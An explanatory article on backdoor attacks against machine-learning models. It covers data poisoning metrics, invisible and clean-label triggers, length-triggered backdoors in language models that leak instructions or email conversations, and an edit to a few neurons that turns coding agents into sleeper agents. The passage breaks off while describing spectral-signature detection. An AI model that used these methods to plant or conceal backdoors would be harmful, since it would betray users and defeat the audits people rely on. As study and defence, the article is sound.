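# What a practical backdoor attack requires: hidden training data, triggers that survive the camera, and persistence through later training

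## What a backdoor attack is and what a practical one needs

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger might be a few pixels in the corner of an image, a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a text. Researchers first demonstrated the attack on deep neural networks in 2017, mostly with image classifiers, and by 2026 the concern had spread to AI agents that write and run code.

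The hidden rule is stored in the model's learned numbers, so there is no malicious program for a virus scanner to find. A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is an input subtly altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. An attacker making an adversarial example has to find a weakness the model already has, while a backdoor attacker chooses a trigger and then adds the weakness to the model.

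Planting a backdoor is fairly easy in a laboratory, but much harder when other people inspect the data, the trigger has to work through a camera, and the model's owner keeps changing the model after training.

### Training, labels and fine-tuning

An image classifier takes in an image and produces a probability for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The classifier computes these probabilities using layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on the result. A large network has millions of weights, and developers almost always use training to find them instead of setting them by hand.

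To train a classifier, a developer collects examples and labels each one ("stop sign", "speed limit"). A loss function measures how far the network's probabilities are from the label, giving a single number that is large when the network is confidently wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total loss, with the labels as its only standard of correctness. Afterwards the developer checks the network on images held back from training, which cover only the kinds of input the developer thought to include.

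Training from scratch takes a lot of computing time, so many developers fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own. Others have a contractor or a cloud service do all the training, and almost everyone uses data that strangers produced.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker gets some poisoned samples into the training set, each one carrying the trigger and the label of the attacker's target class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write what the training algorithm then does as

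$$\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\theta}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{|D^b|} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{|D^p|} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ is its probabilities on input $x$, and $L$ is the loss. $D^b$ is the set of benign samples with their labels $y$, and $D^p$ is the set of poisoned samples $\tilde{x}$ with their labels $\tilde{y}$. The two sums are written separately for the reader, but the algorithm trains on all the samples as a single set and lowers the total loss.

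That total can only get small if the network does well on both parts. Suppose the training set has thousands of plain stop signs labelled "stop", and some stop signs that have a yellow sticker and are labelled "speed limit". A network that ignored stickers would have a high loss on every stickered sign, and one that classified all stop signs as speed limits would do far worse. The sticker is the only thing that distinguishes the mislabelled signs, so the rule "sticker means speed limit" removes most of the loss with little effect on the other examples. Nobody has to tamper with the algorithm, because it learns this rule by training normally on the bad examples.

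Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran the first experiments of this kind in *BadNets*. They observed that an attacker free to choose the network's layout could build two networks, one to do the real task and one to detect the trigger and override the first one's answer. But a customer who had specified the layout would notice the extra network, so the researchers asked whether a single ordinary network could do both jobs with the right weights.

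The BadNets experiments began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The researchers copied randomly chosen training images, added a mark to the bottom right corner (either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels), gave the copies wrong labels and added them to the training set. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. With the single-pixel mark, the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give marked digits the attacker's label in at most 0.09% of cases. In another variant, the attack aimed to make the network label every marked digit as the next digit up, and this worked on more than 99% of marked images.

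The setting made the attack easier. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner was dark in every unmarked image, so no unmarked digit could set off the backdoor. They report success with marked copies making up 10% of the training data, which is a lot to hide from anyone inspecting it.

Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment was closer to a real use. The network had to find signs in a dataset of 8,612 photographs from a car-mounted camera and sort them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The researchers digitally pasted a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower onto stop signs, and labelled the altered signs as speed-limit signs. Each trigger was about the size a Post-it note would be on a real sign.

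| Trigger | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limit | Average accuracy on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

The network backdoored with the bomb trigger was 76.3% accurate on clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. The average accuracy doesn't show this gap, but a customer who checked each class separately might well have asked about it.

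Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a backdoor learned from digitally pasted triggers can fire on a real object, but not how often it does. They found that part of the effect survived when a second user retrained the network on Swedish signs.

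### How researchers measure an attack

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For a benign test set $D_{ts}$ and a classifier $F$,

$$A = \frac{\#\{F(x_i) = y_i\}}{|D_{ts}|}$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's output. With target class $t$ and a test set $D^p_{ts}$ of triggered inputs,

$$ASR = \frac{\#\{F(\tilde{x}_i) = t\}}{|D^p_{ts}|}$$

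Guo and colleagues measure the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered test inputs from every class except the target class. Including the target class would inflate the rate. With ten equally sized classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 10% just from classifying the target-class inputs correctly.

A trigger can also cause errors in a model that has no backdoor, since a sticker covers part of the sign. When Gu and colleagues tested their honest network on signs with the yellow square, its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. In a version of the attack where any wrong answer counted as success, the backdoored network's accuracy on the same kind of image was 1.3%. The honest network's result is needed to show that most of the damage came from the backdoor.

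The false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the attacker's output. Clean accuracy is a poor substitute for it. If the trigger is a yellow sticker and the clean test set contains no yellow objects near signs, the model can score very well and still produce the attacker's output when a yellow leaf appears near a sign.

Two further numbers describe the dataset. The poisoning ratio $\alpha$ is the share of poisoned samples in the whole training set, and the class poisoning ratio $\beta_k$ is their share among the samples labelled as class $k$:

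$$\alpha = \frac{|D^p|}{|D^p| + |D^b|} \qquad\qquad \beta_k = \frac{|D^p_k|}{|D^p_k| + |D^b_k|}$$

They can differ a lot. Take a training set of 50,000 images in ten equal classes of 5,000. An attacker alters 500 images from the other nine classes and relabels them as the target class. The total is still 50,000, so the poisoning ratio is 500/50,000, or 1%. The target class now holds its own 5,000 images plus the 500 newcomers, so its class poisoning ratio is 500/5,500, or 9.1%. (Had the attacker added 500 altered copies and left the originals in place, as in the digit experiment, the total would be 50,500 and the poisoning ratio a shade under 1%. The class poisoning ratio would not change.)

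The difference matters to anyone who checks the data by eye. Someone who looks at 100 random images from the whole set has about a 37% chance of seeing no poisoned images. Someone who looks at 100 random images from the target class should expect to see about nine poisoned ones, and has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing none.

A poisoning ratio that sounds small can still fill most of the target class with poisoned images. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared several attacks at a poisoning ratio of 10%, using 100,000 photographs in 200 classes of 500. That puts 10,000 poisoned images in a class with at most 500 genuine ones, so more than 95% of the class is poisoned. The triggers in the paper's own attack are invisible to the eye, but anyone who opened that class would still see that the labels were wrong.

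### Two goals and three requirements

Guo and colleagues say that every backdoor attack has two basic goals, a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of an honest model. An attacker who has trained a test model can measure both of them alone, on one computer, in an afternoon. The requirements that they list separately depend on what other people do to the data, the trigger and the model:

- Poisoned data indistinguishability. Where someone else trains the model, that person may inspect the dataset, so poisoned samples should look as much like benign ones as possible. The trigger should be close to imperceptible.
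- Trigger robustness. Where the trigger is a real object, it must still activate the backdoor after a camera has turned the scene into pixels, which for visual triggers may mean coping with changes of viewpoint, distance and lighting.
- Backdoor robustness. The backdoor must survive minor changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, retraining, or pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it cheaper to run. How much of the ASR remains after such changes is the backdoor's persistence.

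Indistinguishability applies to labels as well as images. Guo and colleagues argue that an inspector would easily spot a wrong label in most cases. This is a weakness of corrupted-label attacks, in which poisoned samples carry wrong labels, and the reason for clean-label attacks, in which the labels match what the images show. Guo and colleagues allow an exception when the poisoning ratio is tiny, because a few wrong labels may go unnoticed. This seems reasonable, since real datasets contain labelling mistakes.

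An attack can reach both goals and still be useless in practice. The digit backdoors had near-perfect ASR and barely reduced clean accuracy, but their training data contained thousands of plainly mislabelled digits, and a camera would be unlikely to capture a one-pixel-wide trigger intact.

Li and colleagues use a different list of attacker goals: effectiveness, stealthiness and sustainability. Effectiveness combines high ASR and normal clean accuracy, which Guo and colleagues treat as two basic goals. Stealthiness means a concealed trigger and a small share of poisoned samples, which is roughly poisoned data indistinguishability. Guo and colleagues, however, use "stealthiness at test time" to mean normal clean accuracy. Sustainability means that the attack still works under common backdoor defences.

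Sustainability and backdoor robustness are similar, but sustainability, as Li and colleagues describe it, assumes a defender who suspects a backdoor and runs tools to find or remove it, while backdoor robustness assumes a user who suspects nothing and fine-tunes the model because the job requires it. A backdoor could have either property without the other. Pruning is relevant to both, since people prune models to save computing power and also to remove backdoors.

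The list by Li and colleagues omits trigger robustness because their threat model assumes that the attacker submits image files directly to the finished model, so the trigger never passes through a camera. That assumption fits an online image service but not a car or a door with a face scanner, for which the list by Guo and colleagues is better.

### Which attacker faces which requirement

The requirements depend heavily on who the attacker is. Guo and colleagues distinguish full control, where the attacker trains the model, from partial control, where someone else trains it and the attacker can influence only the data and sometimes the labels. Four typical attackers fall into these two categories.

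| Attacker | Control | Poisoned data indistinguishability | Trigger robustness | Backdoor robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor of web data | Partial; usually no say over labels | Applies | Only if a camera or other sensor supplies the input | Applies if training continues after the poisoned data went in, or if someone prunes the model |
| Crowdworker who collects and labels images | Partial, including labels | Applies; wrong labels are the main risk | As above | As above |
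| Outsourced trainer | Full | Falls away unless the client audits the data | As above | Applies if the client adapts the model |
| Supplier of open weights | Full | Falls away unless the supplier publishes the data | As above | Nearly always applies, because users adapt what they download |

Trigger robustness is the same in every row because it depends on the system under attack. The trigger has to survive the same camera whether the attacker is a crowdworker or a cloud company.

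The web contributor has the hardest job. Guo and colleagues describe this attacker as leaving poisoned samples on the internet and waiting for a trainer to collect them. The trainer chooses the labels, may filter the data, and decides what happens to the model next. A crowdworker who controls labels can implant a backdoor more easily, because a wrong label teaches the model to associate the trigger strongly with the target class, but the wrong label can also expose the attack. Guo and colleagues remark that attacks of this type usually assume that no alert defender is checking the data, which is a large assumption to make about a company with a quality-control team.

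An outsourced trainer can poison as much of the training data as it likes, choose the loss function and tune the training settings until the model learns the backdoor. Gu and colleagues, for example, had to change the step size or batch size in some runs before training would converge. The client sees only the finished model, which will pass a test on clean data. An open-weight supplier has the same freedom until it releases the model, but none afterwards.

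Both kinds of access are current concerns for software agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of attacks on coding agents, discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to run malicious code on a victim's machine.

### A hard case: Lazarus

All of this applies to backdoors planted by training on poisoned data. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers presented Lazarus, a method that needs no poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an edit to fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears and then acts for the attacker.

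According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the researchers repurposed neurons that rarely activate in normal use to detect a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command. The method requires no retraining, and the edited model passes standard safety evaluations. In one example the trigger was a change of date, after which the agent fetched and ran outside code with whatever permissions it already had. The attacker must be able to modify the stored weights, for instance through a compromised account or storage system. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

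Editing a network's weights by hand is an old idea. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to do it, and in one experiment they strengthened a backdoor they had planted with poisoned data by multiplying the weights leading into the neurons that responded to the trigger. Guo and colleagues left direct weight edits out of their 2021 survey, citing a lack of flexibility and "limited interest". That judgement no longer holds up for agents with access to a terminal.

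Poisoned data indistinguishability does not apply to Lazarus, which uses no poisoned data. Trigger robustness hardly matters either, because the trigger is a date that reaches the agent as text rather than through a camera. Backdoor robustness still matters if a later user fine-tunes or prunes the model. Pruning could be a particular problem for Lazarus, which takes over neurons that stay dormant on benign inputs. Li and colleagues describe an established defence that removes those neurons, but it is unclear whether one could prune a large agent model this way without harming it.

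So the list holds up only in part. Its first item, hidden training data, is a special case of a broader requirement that whatever the defender can inspect must look normal. The defender can inspect the dataset if the attacker contributed web data, and the weights if the attacker edited them. Lazarus does leave a trace in the weights, because an implant of this kind tends to make large changes to a few weight vectors, whereas fine-tuning shifts weights broadly. According to Help Net Security, the company therefore advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. The company also found that frontier AI agents can pick out anomalous edits when asked to look, although Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, cautioned that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection needs the original weights.

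In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security firm Exabeam, questioned the evidence for the AI auditors. He objected that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. His objection applies less to directly comparing weights, which detects any edit, although someone must still judge whether the change is legitimate. The comparison also needs a trustworthy original, and a supplier who plants the backdoor before the first release never publishes a clean version.

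## Poisoned data that look normal to people

Poisoned data often have to get past a person who looks through the images and their labels. Researchers call an attack "stealthy" if they think this person wouldn't notice anything, and they use the word for at least three different properties.

### What "stealthy" can mean

The trigger may be invisible, so that someone looking at the poisoned image can't tell it was changed. The label may fit the content, so that a picture of a bird is labeled "bird", whatever else is in it. Or the trigger may be visible but so ordinary that someone inspecting the image doesn't suspect it.

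A poisoned image can look normal in one respect but not in another. The sample-specific triggers of Li and colleagues are invisible, but the images carry wrong labels. A white square in the corner of a bird photograph is easy to see, even if the photograph is correctly labelled. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as a chosen employee. The glasses look ordinary, but to train this backdoor the attacker has to label photographs of other people with the employee's name, and a colleague would notice the wrong names.

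People also have more time to inspect training data than inputs to a working system. A training set may sit on a server for years, whereas a working system often answers an input within a fraction of a second, without a human ever seeing it. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to justify the common trick of making the trigger faint in the training data and stronger when the attacker uses it.

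### Triggers that are hard to see

The oldest method is blending. The attacker mixes a pattern $k$ into a benign image $x$, pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda k + (1-\lambda)x$$

The blend ratio $\lambda$ runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (the pattern alone). With $\lambda = 0.1$, a bright pattern pixel of 250 (out of 255) turns a bright image pixel of 240 into 241, a change nobody will see. The same pattern pixel turns a dark image pixel of 10 into 34. So a blended pattern can disappear against a bright sky but show up clearly against a dark wall.

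Chen and colleagues recommend blending the trigger into the poisoned samples with a small weight $\lambda$ and using a larger $\lambda$ when attacking the trained model, because the attack success rate (ASR) rises with $\lambda$. They also found that random noise can be blended in more strongly than a cartoon picture before people notice it. With about 50 poisoned samples, they reached an ASR above 90% on a face-recognition system, although the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set. In a later comparison, Li and colleagues used a blended trigger with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a poisoning ratio of 10%, and reached an ASR of 95.8% on photographs of objects and 99.1% on faces.

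Other attackers add a small perturbation, a pattern of slight brightness changes with a cap on how much any pixel may change. A common cap is 16 of the 255 levels. The strongest result of this kind comes from Zeng and colleagues, whose attack reached an ASR of 97.36% with a poisoning ratio of 0.05%. When they tightened the cap to 2 levels, the ASR fell to about 31%. The cap is easy to enforce, but how visible a perturbation is also depends on the image. Speckle of 16 levels is much easier to see on a smooth blue sky than on gravel.

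In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) slightly shift an image's existing pixels without adding anything, as if the picture were printed on a rubber sheet and tugged at a few points. The trigger is this warp, which is the same in every poisoned image. They reason that people are good at spotting something foreign in a picture but bad at noticing small geometric distortions. They avoided plain rotations and changes of perspective because ordinary photographs taken from another angle already contain them.

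Nguyen and Tran's first networks learned to detect pixel-level traces left by the warping process instead of the warp itself. To fix this, they also trained on images with other, random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp went with the target class. With a poisoning ratio of 10%, the ASR was between 98.8% and 99.9% on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the network correctly classified 94.2% of clean images and 93.6% of images with a random warp.

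Nguyen and Tran then tested whether people could see the trigger. They took 25 traffic-sign images, made a poisoned copy of each, and asked 40 people to judge which of the 50 images were genuine. They repeated this for five attacks and told participants beforehand how the attacks worked.

| Trigger | Poisoned images taken for genuine | Genuine images taken for poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
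| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Faint stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% |

Warping is clearly the hardest of the five to see, but participants still caught 61% of the warped signs. Nguyen and Tran describe the 38.6% they missed as not far from the 50% that random guessing would give. That comparison is too generous to the attack. Someone guessing at random would also mistake about half of the clean signs for warped ones, so the two error rates would add up to about 100%. Here they add up to 56%. The participants noticed that a round sign wasn't quite round, or that a straight edge had a slight curve. Traffic signs may be an unusually hard case for this attack, since everyone knows what shape they should be. Warping might be harder to notice in a picture of a frog.

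The blended images were the easiest to spot, and participants caught almost all of them. Blending alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a trigger stays hidden. The result doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, because visibility depends on $\lambda$ and on the pattern.

Nguyen and Tran's poisoned images also have wrong labels. This matters little because their attacker fully controls training and the warp only has to go unnoticed at test time.

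Li and colleagues train one network to hide a short string in an image with as little visible change as possible, and a second network to read the string back. The hidden string leaves a faint noise pattern that differs from image to image, so each image has its own trigger. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.5% on objects and 100% on faces, and it stayed above 95% when 2% were poisoned. Even at 2%, mislabelled images would make up most of the target class.

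Although each trigger is made for one image, it can also work on others, at least for faces. When Li and colleagues added the noise made for one image to another, the attack success rate dropped to 23.3% on objects but only to 98.1% on faces. They suspect this is because faces resemble one another.

Li and colleagues did not run a human test and relied on image metrics and their own judgment. One metric, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is higher when the altered image is closer to the original. On the object photographs it was 45.8 for blending, 27.2 for their own triggers and 25.6 for a plain white square, so by this measure their triggers were much worse than blending and barely better than the square. Yet they judged their own images natural and the blended triggers "quite obvious", especially on dark backgrounds. They were probably right, given how Nguyen and Tran's participants responded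 to the blended signs, in which case the metric is a poor guide to what people notice.

### Labels that fit, and why they make the attack harder

Blending, warping and sample-specific triggers all relied on wrong labels in these experiments. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) argued in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that such samples would arouse suspicion as soon as a person looked at them. The inspector wouldn't need to know about backdoors, because ordinary quality control looks for labelling mistakes.

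In a clean-label attack, as Guo and colleagues define it, the legitimate trainer labels the images, so the attacker needs images that an honest labeller will put in the target class. If the target class is birds, the simplest way is to add the trigger to real images of birds and leave their labels unchanged.

This hardly works, because the network can already recognize the bird without the trigger. A standard loss function gives each example a loss of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the example's label. If a half-trained network assigns "bird" a probability of 0.99 for a correctly labelled bird with a trigger, the loss is about 0.01, and learning the trigger can barely reduce it. If the network assigns "bird" a probability of 0.001 for a truck with the same trigger and the label "bird", the loss is about 6.9, and learning the trigger is the easiest way to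 reduce it.

Zeng and colleagues compared wrong and correct labels on CIFAR-10, with 25 poisoned images out of 50,000. A patch trigger had an ASR of 88.1% with wrong labels and 2.6% with correct ones, and a blended trigger had 78.0% and 1.4%. With correct labels, the ASR passed 90% only when about 70% of the target class, or 3,500 images, carried the trigger. By then, the network's accuracy on clean images of the target class had fallen from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. Checking accuracy class by class would reveal this gap.

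Turner and colleagues altered target-class images so that they were harder for a network to classify but a person would still accept their labels, and then added the trigger. Because the natural features were now harder to use, the trigger was again the easiest clue. They altered the images either by adding adversarial perturbations, the slight pixel changes that fool an ordinary classifier, or by using a generative model to mix in features of other classes.

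The attack still needs a lot of data. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper about a defence, reports a test of the generative version with 25% of the target class poisoned. With ten classes, that is a poisoning ratio of 2.5%, or 1,250 images in CIFAR-10. Before the defence was applied, the ASR was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. When Zeng and colleagues ran the perturbation version with only 25 images, the ASR was 3.2%. The attacker also needs images from the other classes to make the poisoned samples, which is awkward for someone who contributes photographs of one thing to a dataset that others assemble.

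### Hidden triggers and Narcissus

The hidden-trigger attack of Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) keeps the visible trigger out of the training data. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, the attacker starts with an image from the target class, say a dog, and an image from another class that carries the trigger. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of the dog image until a network's latent representation of it (the internal activations that encode it) is close to the representation of the triggered image. A person still sees a dog and labels the image "dog". During training, the network learns to associate that region of its latent space with the label "dog". When the attacker later presents an image with the real trigger, its representation falls in the same region, so the network classifies it as a dog.

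An inspector who knew the trigger and searched the dataset for it would find nothing, which is not true of any other attack in this section. But the attacker must know, or be able to imitate, the network that produces the representations. Saha and colleagues tested the attack on models fine-tuned from a network the attacker knew. The attack also works on inputs from only one chosen class at a time.

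When Zeng and colleagues ran the hidden-trigger attack themselves with 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it reached an ASR of 4.9% on the source class. It did no better on two other datasets. This isn't quite a fair comparison, since earlier papers mostly used poisoning ratios between 5% and 20%. The result means that the attack needs more samples or more knowledge than it had here, not that it fails in the setting it was built for.

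Narcissus, the attack by Zeng and colleagues, takes a different approach to the clean-label problem. Earlier attackers chose an arbitrary trigger and then fought to make the network notice it beside the natural features. Zeng and colleagues compute a trigger that already looks to a network like the target class:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \sum_{(x,t) \in D_t} L(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta), t)$$

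Here $D_t$ is a set of images from the target class $t$, $\delta$ is the pattern that the attacker adds to them, and $\Delta$ is the set of patterns within the cap of 16 levels. The surrogate $f_{\text{sur}}$ is a stand-in network that the attacker trains on similar public images and then briefly on $D_t$. Minimising the loss $L$ gives the faint pattern that makes the surrogate most confident that a picture of a bird shows a bird. Because this pattern is a concentrated version of the natural features, it no longer competes with them. The attacker needs no images from the victim's other classes and no access to the victim's model.

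| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poisoning ratio | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | 0.05% | 97.4% |
| PubFig (celebrity faces) | 3 of 12,454 | 0.024% | 99.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 of 100,000 | 0.05% | 85.8% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed on any of the three. Zeng and colleagues list an attack success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, which suggests that the attack depends on the 25 poisoned images. This comparison matters because a trigger built this way is close to an adversarial example, which could also fool a network trained without poisoned data.

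The results look slightly better than they are, for two reasons. The attacker triples the trigger's strength at test time, so the ASR was measured with a pattern of up to 48 levels, while the claim of invisibility applies to the 16-level pattern in the training data. Zeng and colleagues also did not test that claim on people. They assumed, as earlier papers had, that people would not notice a perturbation within the cap.

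The researchers also tested Narcissus in front of a camera. They replaced the faint full-image pattern with a small square patch, computed under random rotations, positions and hue changes so that it would still work in a real scene. They added the patch to 50 correctly labelled bullfrog pictures in Tiny-ImageNet, trained a network, and held up the patch on a phone screen. In their video, the network's prediction switches to "bullfrog" when the patch appears. The predictions of networks poisoned in the same way with a white square or random noise did not switch.

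The evidence is a video and some screenshots, with no count of successes and failures, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how often. The labels still fit the training images, but if a camera can detect the square patch on a phone screen, an inspector could also see it in those images. The demonstration doesn't settle the larger question of whether clean labels and physical triggers can be combined.

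### Triggers in text

Triggers are harder to hide in text than in images, because a reader sees every word but can miss faint changes to pixels. The earliest attacks on language models inserted a rare word or an odd string of characters. A reader may take one of these for a typing error, but the same error in dozens of samples, always with the same label, looks deliberate. Later attacks rewrote each poisoned text to follow a particular grammatical pattern or style. These texts can read as normal prose, with a pattern that is visible only across many samples.

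A common sentence structure is a less conspicuous trigger than a nonsense word, but people use such structures all the time, so the trigger may fire on innocent text. A nonsense word almost never appears by accident. Rare words also seem easier for a model to learn. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to misbehave only when a text was long and began with a rare token. With ordinary sampling of the training data, the model relied on the token and began to respond to it in texts that were too short. They had to add extra near-miss examples before the model responded only when both conditions were met.

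The main attack in *MetaBackdoor*, published in May 2026, uses only the length of a text as its trigger. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it needs some signal of their order to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". That signal also carries information about the text's length. The attacker picks ordinary texts above a certain length and gives them the target label. These texts have no distinctive word, phrase or style, and their length is unremarkable.

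Wen and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models, typically on 3,000 clean samples and 300 poisoned ones. When the models sorted news articles by topic, the ASR was between 97% and 100%. With only 90 poisoned samples, it averaged 91.4%. The dataset was small, so if it still had 3,000 clean samples, the poisoning ratio was 2.9%, far above the ratios for Narcissus. The ASR also includes texts that belong in the target class anyway, and a model without the backdoor scored 25% on the same measure.

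To find out what the model had learned, Wen and colleagues fed it short texts, well below the threshold of 90 tokens, and changed only the position numbers attached to the tokens. When they added the same amount to every number, the model still gave the target label to 24.2% of the texts, its normal rate. Doubling the gaps between the numbers raised this to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Adding padding that the model ignores had no effect. So the model responds to how far apart the tokens appear to be, not to the physical size of the input. The threshold is not exact, and texts a token or so short of the intended length can also set off the backdoor.

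A length trigger can also activate without any action by the attacker at the time. In one experiment, a backdoored model was meant to write a command emailing the conversation to an outsider once the chat grew long. It wrote the command with the correct contents in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and in 75% of those over 700, though the second figure comes from only 32 trials. The user had typed nothing unusual. The email would be sent only if the surrounding software ran the command without asking for approval.

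*MetaBackdoor* shows again that people can spot an attack even when its trigger is invisible. The texts are clean, but their labels are wrong. A reader who finds a long football article labeled as world news has caught a poisoned sample, even without knowing that length is the trigger. Samples for the more harmful versions are easier to spot, because in them an assistant answers a harmless question by reciting its own confidential instructions or emailing a chat history to a stranger. Wen and colleagues describe a poisoned batch as "seemingly benign", which is true only of the questions.

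Later training weakened the backdoor without removing it. During fine-tuning on programming tasks, Wen and colleagues planted the version that leaks confidential instructions. They then fine-tuned the model on a different task, using clean news articles, and the attack success rate dropped to about 40%. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an accuracy check would not have revealed it. Retraining from scratch on clean data would eliminate the backdoor.

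### What a manual audit would catch

Suppose 50 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, and an inspector looks at 1,000 images chosen at random. Each poisoned image has a 2% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none of them is about $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, so the inspector has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one.

Meeting a poisoned image is not the same as recognising it. If the inspector recognises one in ten, each poisoned image has only a 0.2% chance of being both seen and flagged. The chance of flagging at least one is $1 - 0.998^{50}$, or about 10%. In general, with $m$ poisoned images, a share $q$ of the dataset inspected and a recognition rate $r$,

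$$P(\text{at least one flagged}) \approx 1 - (1 - qr)^m$$

Wrong labels matter because they push $r$ towards 1, which raises the inspector's chance of flagging at least one poisoned image back towards 64%. When $r$ is one in ten, an inspector would have to look at about 29,000 of the 50,000 images for a 95% chance of flagging one. Using fewer poisoned images also helps the attacker. With 25, as in the Narcissus experiment on CIFAR-10, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains one falls to 40%, and the chance of flagging one at the same $r$ falls to about 5%.

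The calculation leaves out false alarms. Nguyen and Tran's participants recognised 61% of warped images, which would give the inspector a 46% chance of flagging at least one. But they also rejected 17.4% of genuine images. At that rate, an inspector checking 1,000 images, one of them poisoned, would raise about 174 false alarms and find at most one poisoned image. A wrong label is easy to confirm on a second look, but it is hard to confirm that a sign is slightly bent without the original photograph.

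Neither rate is likely to carry over to a real audit. The participants knew that they were looking for tampering and had learned what kind. Half of the images were poisoned, so they had constant practice, whereas an inspector who sees one poisoned image in a thousand has probably stopped looking by then. The set also included the clean original of every poisoned image, so participants could compare the two. These conditions should make the attack look easier to catch than it would be in practice. On the other hand, the participants judged the images without their labels. With the labels beside them, as in a real dataset, most people would have spotted the mislabelled signs at once.

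The 2,000 answers per attack cover only 25 photographs of traffic signs, so they are weak evidence about faces, animals or medical scans. The study is still much better evidence than a pixel cap or a signal-to-noise ratio, because its answers came from people. A more realistic test would have ordinary labellers do a routine quality check on labelled images, with no warning and one poisoned image in a thousand. The one-in-ten recognition rate used above is an assumption, and Nguyen and Tran's test can't replace it with a measured rate.

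## Poisoned data that look normal to statistical detectors

A human inspector sees an image and its label, but a defender can also train a model on the suspect data and examine the model's latent representation of each image. Two images that look equally innocent to a person may have very different representations. In November 2018 two teams published ways to use these representations to clean a dataset. The defender trains a model that may well contain the backdoor, uses it to find the poisoned samples, removes them and trains a new model on the rest.

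### Why poisoned samples stand out

Suppose the "bird" class contains 5,000 birds and 250 mislabeled trucks that carry a trigger. The trained model classifies both as "bird", but it relies on wings and beaks for the birds and on the trigger for the trucks. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training amplifies the trigger inside the network because the trigger alone can predict the label. When they ran the same statistics on raw pixels, the ordinary variation between pictures hid the trigger.

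Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, give the assumption behind such methods its name, latent separability. Let $f$ be the part of the trained model that turns an input into its latent representation. For each class $c$, collect the representations of all samples with that label:

$$H^c = \{f(\tilde{x}_i) : \tilde{y}_i = c\}$$

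Latent separability holds if the poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters in the latent space, while each other class forms a single cluster. A detector needs both conditions because if clean classes also split into two clusters, the defender couldn't tell which split came from an attack.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method looks for the direction in which a class's representations vary most:

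1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the representation $R(x_i)$ of every sample in a class.
2. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, $\bar{R}$.
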